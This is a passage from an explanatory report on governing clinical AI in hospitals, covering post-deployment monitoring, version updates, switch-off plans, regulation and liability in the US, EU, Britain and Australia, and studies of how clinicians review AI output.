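LLMs may take over some of the manual checking. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues tried ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automated monitor for Aidoc, a commercial hemorrhage detector, on 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc flagged 13,569 scans as positive over six months. Checking those by hand at two minutes each would take about 450 hours and would not find the bleeds that Aidoc missed.

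AI scribes need a different method because no later diagnosis shows whether a note was complete. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. A clinician who reads a fluent note first may not remember an allergy it left out.

### Handling an update

Monitoring detects a bad update only after it has reached patients. A hospital can prevent some of the harm from bad updates through version pinning, in which the vendor keeps supplying one named version until the hospital agrees to change. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital also keep its own record of the version in use. Without that record, investigators would depend on the vendor to identify the version that produced a harmful output.

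An AI system can be updated without changing its model. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists prompts, task instructions, knowledge sources and permissions among the changes after which a laboratory should consider retesting. Allowing an AI to place orders can add more risk than upgrading its model.

A careful update goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor describes what has changed. (In the US, regulators can approve some kinds of change in advance.)
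2. The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases, and clinicians review every decision that differs.
3. The new version runs silently beside the old one on live data.
4. If it passes, it starts at an earlier stage of supervision, for example with a clinician approving every output again.
5. The hospital keeps the old version ready to restore, and sets new baselines for its control charts.

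Comparing the two versions' decisions case by case matters because an average can hide new errors. Suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 40. The new version may have fixed 35 of the old errors and added 25 new ones. Reviewers who have learned where the old version tends to fail won't know to look for them.

The amount of retesting should depend on how many decisions an update changes and how serious those decisions are, since repeating the whole process for a corrected spelling would waste clinicians' time. Pinning a version has risks too, because an old version may contain a security flaw or follow an outdated guideline, and vendors eventually stop supporting it. Failing to update can also leave patients with the worse system, as happened at the hospitals that kept Epic's first sepsis model.

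### Switch-off plans

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that US health systems have begun to design the "kill switch" for an AI tool before the tool launches. They must also do the harder work of ensuring that someone on duty at night has the authority to use the switch, knows what would justify doing so, and can tell every affected ward.

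Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow in advance, so that taking a tool offline does not disrupt care. If a sepsis model is switched off, for example, nurses might go back to scoring vital signs by hand at fixed times. If an AI that renews prescriptions is switched off, somebody has to find the requests it was still processing. When a tool is switched off because of a dangerous fault, clinicians also have to review its recent decisions and contact patients who may have been harmed.

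Switching off an AI system can leave staff with much more work. A breast screening programme that had cut its staff to match the 44% reduction in reading workload in the MASAI trial would need about 79% more reading capacity on the day it switched the AI off. Unless it had spare radiologists, women would wait longer for results, and managers might be tempted to leave a doubtful system running.

Staff may also be worse at the task than they used to be, although the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on this. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how clinicians perform without AI. A hospital could combine the audit with a drill by turning the tool off for a planned shift and measuring how long the work takes and what staff miss.

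### What hospitals do in practice

Surveys suggest that many hospitals do much less than this. In 2022, about a quarter of the hospitals surveyed for Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) were using AI for medical imaging, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. By 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring after launch, according to the national survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most of those had no continuous check for drift, so fewer than 30% of all hospitals had one. The same review reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after launch, and wrongly calls this a majority.

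Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil does not give the review's title or authors, which makes the claim hard to check.

The finding does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live. A study may end soon after launch, or leave out routine arrangements that its authors thought uninteresting. There were also only twelve studies, so even if they were typical and their reports complete, up to 22% of deployments could have a mechanism for human oversight after launch. The result is still worrying, because people who publish studies of their AI are probably more careful than average.

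Evidence from Britain is similar but limited. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two NHS deployments and found that plans for monitoring and stopping the AI were less complete at launch than arrangements for purchasing and data protection. In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration plans compliance action against some suppliers of AI scribes. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the regulator found inadequate monitoring and products that had expanded beyond their original purpose.

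*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous, so nobody can yet tell hospitals which method works best. Small hospitals also lack the staff to run a programme like Stanford's, so Fang and colleagues want vendors to share the monitoring work.

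### Logging incidents

Some harm will not show up on monitoring charts, so hospitals rely on people to report it. Most already have a system for reporting falls, wrong doses and near misses. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke Health in North Carolina added an AI flag to its existing system instead of building a second one. When someone flags a report, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the usual review. They record each event's severity, its cause and their response, even if nobody was harmed. A separate log holds complaints that are not safety events, such as a confusing screen.

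The flag helps only if the person reporting knows AI was involved. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals, but they rarely see the software. A nurse may report a delayed antibiotic without knowing that a sepsis model had scored the patient as low risk. AI's role in an omission is probably especially easy to miss, because there is no wrong order to point to.

Recall figures include only faults that someone found. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the faults behind these early recalls were probably present from the start, so monitoring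 matters most in the first months, before drift has had much time to develop.

Nobody seems to have counted how many incidents involving clinical AI go unrecorded. A hospital could estimate its own number by comparing staff reports with an audit of patient records by people who have not seen those reports. Suppose staff report 20 incidents in a year, and the auditors find 30, including six that staff had reported. This suggests that staff reported about 20% of incidents, and that the true total is around 100. That estimate is probably still too low, because the most obvious incidents are the most likely to appear in both counts, and neither staff nor auditors will find an error that left no trace in the record.

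## Who approves clinical AI and who answers for harm

A hospital that finds a fault in its AI can switch it off, but other hospitals may keep using the same product. Regulators, professional boards and courts have wider powers, though each examines only part of the problem. The AI in the hazard-log example drafts prescriptions for urinary infections, and four bodies might stop it or punish someone for its mistakes.

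| Body | What it examines | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether a product is safe and effective for the use its maker states | Software outside the legal definition of a medical device |
| Hospital committee | Whether the product suits the hospital's patients, staff and records | Anything the vendor keeps secret |
| Professional board | The conduct of a licensed clinician | The developer and the software |
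| Court | One injury, after it has happened | Near misses, and patients who never sue |

### Decision support that escapes the FDA

In 2016 the US Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that law. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of the criteria described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026):

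1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The urinary-infection AI could meet all four criteria. It reads text and laboratory results, it advises a practitioner, and it could list the results and the guideline behind each draft. Its maker could then sell it without FDA review. If the AI also read photographs of urine test strips, it would fail the first criterion. It would fail the third if it advised patients directly, because decision support for patients and caregivers generally remains a device, according to the CITI Program, a training organisation.

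The 2026 guidance relaxed the rules somewhat. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the FDA will still consider time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm that gives a nurse a few minutes to respond is therefore more likely to count as a device than the urinary-infection AI.

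The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons for a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. To meet the criterion, software should show relevant facts about the patient and what is known and unknown, according to another article in the National Law Review. For example, a line reading "medicines supplied by hospitals: unknown" might prompt a practitioner to ask about methotrexate.

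But the criterion concerns what the maker intends. The maker need not show that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, or that they catch errors when they do. In the experiments on explanations, physicians often accepted wrong advice that seemed well supported. An LLM's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. Makers generally decide for themselves whether a product is exempt, so the FDA may not look at a doubtful case unless somebody complains.

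Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring rules that aren't based on a product's actual risk. A new framework for devices would still not cover software that doesn't meet the definition of a device.

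### Updates within an agreed plan

The maker of a regulated device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean a new application for every version. To avoid this, US law has since 2022 allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks.

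Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding on brain scans and plans to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a test set of scans that the company did not use for training. The company could release versions that pass, and only those, without another application. Adding skull fracture detection would change the software's intended use, so the company would have to apply again.

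These plans have the same weakness as other gates, because a company can keep trying until it passes. If the test set contains 200 bleeds, a version that truly detects only 90% of them has about a 21% chance of reaching the pass mark. Over five attempts, each with new scans, the chance of passing at least once is about 69%. A good plan would limit attempts or require the company to report the failures.

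The FDA approves the plan rather than each new version, so a hospital still has reason to compare versions on its own patients. Software that isn't regulated as a medical device needs no plan, so the maker of the urinary-infection AI, for example, could replace the underlying LLM whenever its contract with the practices allowed.

### How a hospital committee decides

When a product needs no FDA review, a hospital's AI committee may be the first independent body to examine it. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance for such committees with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary and is not a condition of accreditation.

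Stanford Health Care published a more detailed process in 2024, called FURM (fair, useful and reliable models). In outline, a proposal goes through these steps:

1. The department that wants the AI describes the problem, the patients affected and what staff would do with the output.
2. Analysts simulate whether acting on the output would help, given how many staff are available.
3. They estimate whether the hospital could afford to keep the system running.
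4. Ethics reviewers look for conflicts between the values of the people it would affect.
5. Technical staff check that the necessary data will be available in live use, and plan the deployment.
6. The team writes a plan for monitoring and evaluation, and the hospital's leaders decide whether to go ahead.

An accurate system can still fail the second or fifth step. For the urinary-infection AI, the second step would show whether practitioners have time to check each draft. At the fifth step, someone should discover that prescriptions from hospital clinics exist only in scanned letters the AI cannot read.

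Stanford had assessed six systems by the time it published its process, and two had moved on to planning and implementation. The process evidently does not approve everything quickly. It is harder to tell whether the process picks the right systems, because nobody learns how the others would have performed.

*Clinical Domain* attributes a sepsis system's good results at the Cleveland Clinic to rigorous local validation and later monitoring. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the system identified 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth as many false alerts. The clinic reported these figures itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from the validation rather than from a better model. The chapter says that hospitals more commonly deploy a tool based on the vendor's accuracy figures and turn to governance after patients have been harmed.

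### The European Union

The urinary-infection AI would face closer scrutiny in the European Union. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. This applies even if the clinician can review the reasons for the software's output.

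The EU's AI Act builds on this classification. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. The notified body can then check compliance with both laws in one procedure.

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

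- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these duties cover most of the conditions for effective review, but the hospital largely decides how much time reviewers get. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate an LLM's output critically and still did worse when given flawed advice, so requiring only awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard.

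These requirements do not apply yet. Changes to the Act agreed in 2026 moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Existing device law still regulates medical devices in the meantime. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed reforming that law so that the AI Act's requirements would apply to medical devices mainly through it, because makers had complained of duplicated work.

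### Britain and Australia

Device rules in Great Britain still put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where the maker certifies its own product. The NHS safety standards partly make up for this by requiring hazard logs and safety cases. The clinical safety officer who signs off the work must be a registered clinician, but usually works for the organisation whose product or service is under review. No outside body has to approve the safety case before the software is used in patient care.

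Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, decides whether a product is a medical device based on its intended purpose. A general-purpose LLM is not a medical device if its developer does not intend it for medical use. A company that builds the same LLM into a product for diagnosis or treatment becomes the manufacturer of a medical device and takes on the legal duties of one. The maker of the urinary-infection AI would have these duties even though another company trained the model.

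Australia exempts some decision support software from registration if it only advises health professionals, does not process medical images or signals, and does not replace clinical judgement. Unlike exempt software in the US, this software remains a medical device and must meet basic safety and performance requirements.

An AI scribe that only transcribes consultations is not a medical device, but it can easily become one if an update starts suggesting diagnoses. A patient who asks a general chatbot about her infection may get much the same advice as a medical device would give, without any of the protections that apply to devices.

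### Professional boards

A medical board can discipline a physician who approves a dangerous prescription, but it has no licence to revoke when the software is at fault. In Utah, the licensing board could only urge the state to suspend an AI pilot, and the state refused. The American Medical Association wants only people to hold medical licences. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes a November 2026 policy that rules out licensing AI.

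Medical boards can concentrate responsibility on physicians, the one party they regulate. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards published principles that Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association believed would make physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. He told Law360 that liability should be shared and should depend on who can best reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly. He also suggested that developers could share liability.

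### Claims in court

An injured patient in the US can sue the clinician for care below the professional standard, the hospital for choosing or running the AI system carelessly, or the developer for a defective product. Few court decisions show how these claims will fare when AI is involved.

In 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. If other courts follow this reasoning, developers could protect themselves through contract terms that patients never see. But the ruling comes from one state, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what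 their AI systems do.

Medical Brief reports that Cohen, who co-wrote a report on the subject, said patients may also struggle to get information about how an AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused their injury. Defendants may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted liability between them. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve such questions, though it will take time.

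The type of FDA review a device went through can also affect an injured patient's claim against its maker. Federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of devices that passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Most AI devices take an easier route that depends on similarity to an existing device, and their makers usually get much less protection from lawsuits.

The EU has tried to remove some of the obstacles with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, though the company can rebut the presumption.

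Hospitals can settle some liability questions by contract before anyone is hurt. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to ask how likely an error is, whether someone could catch it, how much harm it could do, and how easily a patient could win a claim. It then recommends bargaining for information to support monitoring, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses, adequate insurance for the developer, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use will not apply. A large hospital group has a better chance of getting these terms than a small practice.

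### The AMA's division of responsibility

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. Its main argument is that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such clauses make one party to a contract pay for claims against the other, so they can undo the division of responsibility that a court or legislature intends.

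An earlier AMA policy, reported in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, gives a principle for dividing the blame. Liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. For the urinary-infection AI, that might work like this:

| How the patient came to receive trimethoprim with methotrexate | Party best placed to prevent it |
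|---|---|
| The AI overlooked methotrexate on the medication list | Developer |
| The practices knew that hospital drugs were missing from the list but did not ask patients about them | Health-care organisation |
| The practitioner saw a clear warning and approved the draft without a good reason | Physician |

Real cases will often fit more than one row. For example, if the AI overlooks a listed drug that the practitioner could also have seen, a court would have to divide the damages.

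Bettelheim reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. Companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. An organisation that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a system whose workings they cannot see.

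### Blame for errors that nobody could catch

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A reviewing clinician may be in this position, since she gives the final approval and the vendor's contract may describe the decision as hers alone. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* summarises a JAMA Health Forum article that describes a no-win situation in which physicians are expected to rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the outcome.

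The methotrexate example supports the argument. If the drug is missing from the medication list, the practitioner sees a sensible draft and a list that shows no interactions. She could catch the error only by asking the patient, and the practices may have bought the AI to save her the time that takes.

Malpractice law only partly protects the reviewing physician. The test is generally whether she acted as a reasonable physician would have, so she should not be liable for an error that no reasonable reviewer could have caught. But a lawsuit is stressful and expensive even for a physician who wins, and an error that was hard to spot among 100 correct drafts can look obvious to a jury that is shown only the draft containing it.

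Another reply is that a clinician who faces no liability has less reason to read carefully. The AMA has an interest in playing this down because it represents physicians. Its proposal covers only physicians who use a product as intended, so it would not necessarily protect someone who approves drafts without reading them. But lawmakers would have to define proper review, and a vendor could write instructions so demanding that few busy clinicians would follow them.

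Medical Economics (2025) reports that in focus groups with 18 surgeons from the US and the EU, most agreed that responsibility remained theirs even when they used AI. Some wanted to share it with others if they had followed the AI's instructions properly. The group was small, and surgeons can often check advice against the anatomy in front of them, unlike practitioners reading a draft.

The most serious objection to a new law that shields physicians is that an injured patient may have nobody to sue if the licensing agreement also shields the developer. The AMA's insurance requirement would help only if the developer could be held liable. A legislature that wants to protect physicians should therefore settle the developer's liability in the same law.

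Testing reviewers with planted errors could make these disputes easier to resolve. A physician who misses a mistake that 95 out of 100 reviewers catch would need to explain why, but if only 20 catch it, the fault more plausibly lies with the developer or with the hospital that relied on review to stop it. Few hospitals will want to collect these figures, since a patient's lawyer could use them to show that the hospital knew its reviewers were missing errors.

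## How the safeguards strengthen and weaken one another

Two reviewers often miss the same mistakes, so a hospital that measures how many errors each one catches can overestimate how well they protect patients together. A more accurate model or a more convincing explanation can also make the person checking the output less effective.

### Two reviewers and 200 errors

In this invented example, an AI makes 10,000 prescribing decisions, 200 of which contain a harmful error. A physician reviews every decision and catches 70% of the errors, missing 60. A pharmacist, who catches 50% of errors, then reviews the same decisions. If the pharmacist's misses are unrelated to the physician's, the pharmacist catches half of the remaining 60 errors, and 30 reach patients.

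Now suppose that half of the errors are hard for both reviewers and half are easy:

| | Errors | Physician catches | Pharmacist catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 20% | 48 |
| Easy | 100 | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| All | 200 | 70% | 50% | 48 |

The average catch rates are the same as before, but 48 errors reach patients instead of 30. The physician misses only the hard errors, and the pharmacist catches just 20% of those. Her 50% average includes easy errors that the physician would already have removed.

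In general, if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the chances that each reviewer misses a particular error, the share that both miss is

$$E[m_1 m_2] = E[m_1]\,E[m_2] + \text{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

Here that is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.09, or 24% of the 200 errors. The covariance is positive when the same errors are hard for both reviewers, and negative when each is good at finding what the other misses. If the pharmacist caught 80% of the errors that the physician found hard and 20% of the others, she would still catch 50% overall, but only 12 errors would reach patients.

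In practice, reviewers do seem to miss some of the same errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite laboratory research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Omissions are probably hard for most reviewers to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be especially difficult to spot. Missing data, such as methotrexate left off the medication list, can also cause both reviewers to miss the same problem.

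### Rarer errors and less watchful reviewers

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search that Chen and Howe describe, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* considers it as one possible reason radiologists miss breast cancers. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

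A more accurate AI could therefore lead its reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a new version of the prescribing AI makes 100 errors instead of 200, and the physician's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. If the physician and pharmacist miss errors independently, and the pharmacist catches the same share as before, 30 errors reach patients, the same number as with the old version.

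That example is probably too pessimistic. In the baggage search, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number missed still fell by 92%. I expect a more accurate AI to help patients in most cases, but by less than its own test results suggest. These experiments also involved looking for objects in images, so they are weak evidence about how carefully a clinician reads her hundredth correct draft.

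### Explanations, queues and agreement rates

Explanations can help a reviewer correct some mistakes and lead the same reviewer to make others. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. But apparent support also made physicians more likely to give up correct answers. Two reviewers who read the same persuasive rationale for a wrong answer may both miss an error that would otherwise have been easy to catch.

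The more cases an AI system escalates out of caution, the less time reviewers have for each one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews in every 10,000 cases. A team with enough time to spend three minutes on each of 2,960 cases would have about two and a quarter minutes for each of 3,920. If hurried reviewers catch fewer errors, the extra escalations could reduce safety overall.

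Agreement rates reflect only the errors that reviewers notice. The physician in the example corrects 140 of the 10,000 decisions, so if she never overrides a correct one, her agreement rate is 98.6%. Suppose the developer uses her corrections to retrain the AI, and the new version no longer makes the 100 easy errors. She now corrects 40 decisions, and the agreement rate rises to 99.6%, above every pass mark in Utah's published terms. The AI makes half as many errors as before, but 48 still reach patients because the reviewers were already catching all the easy ones.

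Overrides would also fall to 40 if the AI had not improved and a tired physician caught only 20% of each kind of error. The override chart would look the same, but 80 errors would reach patients.

All these counts depend on people agreeing on what a harmful error is. Suppose that in 4% of decisions reviewers are evenly split on whether to treat a possible infection now or wait for a test result. An AI with no errors would then have an agreement rate of 98% and fail Legion's first gate, which requires more than 98%. An AI with real errors could pass if it saw fewer of these cases. The health service has to say which choice it wants, or that it accepts either, before it sets a pass mark.

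### Nurses with a misleading AI

Testing the AI and the clinician separately would miss most of these interactions. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested the two together in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) says that every case included a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. The researchers varied what the AI added:

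- nothing;
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care;
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ratings to those who did not.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages compare how well participants told emergencies from other cases, so a drop of more than 100% means they rated emergencies lower than other cases. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, a 120%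 drop would leave them rating emergencies slightly lower.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

The nurses and the AI had different strengths. The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy by themselves, but when nurses saw its misleading predictions for those cases, they got the cases wrong too. In the terms of the prescribing example, the AI's output turned easy errors into hard ones. A hospital that had tested the nurses without the AI would have expected them to catch these mistakes.

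Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) gives the two minimum requirements that Morey and colleagues propose for testing before deployment:

1. Measure the performance of people and AI together.
2. Include cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and examine the results separately.

The second requirement matters because an average can hide rare failures. At the midpoints of the two ranges, nurses do 60% better when the AI is highly accurate and 108% worse when it is badly misleading. If the AI were highly accurate in 95% of cases and badly misleading in the other 5%, nurses would still do about 52% better on average.

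The *AI Frontiers* article also argues that developers should not rely on patching each failure they find, because no test finds them all. It recommends that evaluations concentrate on helping people recognise and recover from failures. It acknowledges that joint testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

The study does not show how often a real AI would mislead nurses this badly. Only 12 participants were licensed, and experienced nurses might be harder to mislead than students. But both requirements seem sound even if the true effect is much smaller.

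### Clinician, AI and the two together

On average, a clinician and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. The combination beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

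Those experiments predate current models, as does the trial in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which ran from late 2023 to April 2024. Physicians scored 43.0% on treatment decisions with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. They scored the stated probabilities by how close these were to the truth. The table shows how clinicians with AI scored relative to each alternative, in points out of 100.

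| | Compared with clinicians alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (four settings) | 0.2 to 1.9 higher | 1.4 to 2.5 lower |
| Possible melanoma (two settings) | 7.1 to 8.4 higher | 2.1 to 3.3 lower |

In two of the X-ray settings, the gain over clinicians alone could be due to chance. In the melanoma study, clinicians gained slightly less when the AI also explained itself, though this difference could also be due to chance. *RareLens* (2026) found that an AI for rare diseases substantially improved physicians' performance, but they still performed worse than the AI alone.

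These studies don't justify removing the clinician. In most of them, someone had already collected the relevant facts, and the scoring didn't weight dangerous errors more heavily. Physicians can also lose marks for sensible restraint. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations unaided and 70.0% after reading an AI's advice, with very few harmful changes. But physicians have to ration tests and appointments, while an AI can list every recommended test without that constraint.

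Khosravi and Huo argue that pairing a clinician with an AI is worth keeping only if the pair beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In routine use, a hospital sees only the combined result, so they propose repeating a random sample of cases without the AI and another without the clinician. Their method repeats more cases where the missing result is hard to predict, where repeating is cheap, and for whichever comparison is closer to failing. In a simulation where one comparison was clearly harder than the other, it correctly recognised a successful combination 77% of the time, against 65% for a standard method. When the comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard one.

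### Planting known errors

Planting errors is a way to measure what reviewers miss, and it may also make reviewers more alert. Airport screening software already inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. In the US, screeners who fall below a monthly standard need retraining.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any extra false alarms. With two possible targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each. A hospital that plants only wrong doses may therefore make its reviewers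 better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing drug.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planted targets with ordinary double reading at the same workload. In their experiment with simulated tumours, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, and they decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. Their groups were small, but false alarms would matter a great deal in the prescribing example, where the AI makes 9,800 correct decisions. If the physician wrongly overrides one percentage point more of them, she adds 98 needless changes.

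The evidence for planting errors to measure reviewers is better, because reviewers' own confidence is a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Many missed the defects but were highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which a reviewer first works out the answer independently and someone then inserts one known error into a verified version. Nobody has yet tested whether this procedure measures clinical competence.

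To find out whether two reviewers miss the same errors, a hospital has to show both of them the same planted errors, including those the first reviewer caught. If 24 out of 100 planted errors got past both a physician and a pharmacist, the true share that both would miss is probably between 17% and 33%. That would be enough to reject the 15% the hospital would expect if their misses were unrelated.

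### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's should be harder to sway. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and compared those who answered before seeing the AI's answer with those who answered after. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the physician disagreed.

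Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Among physicians who answered first, the AI's advice improved those decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

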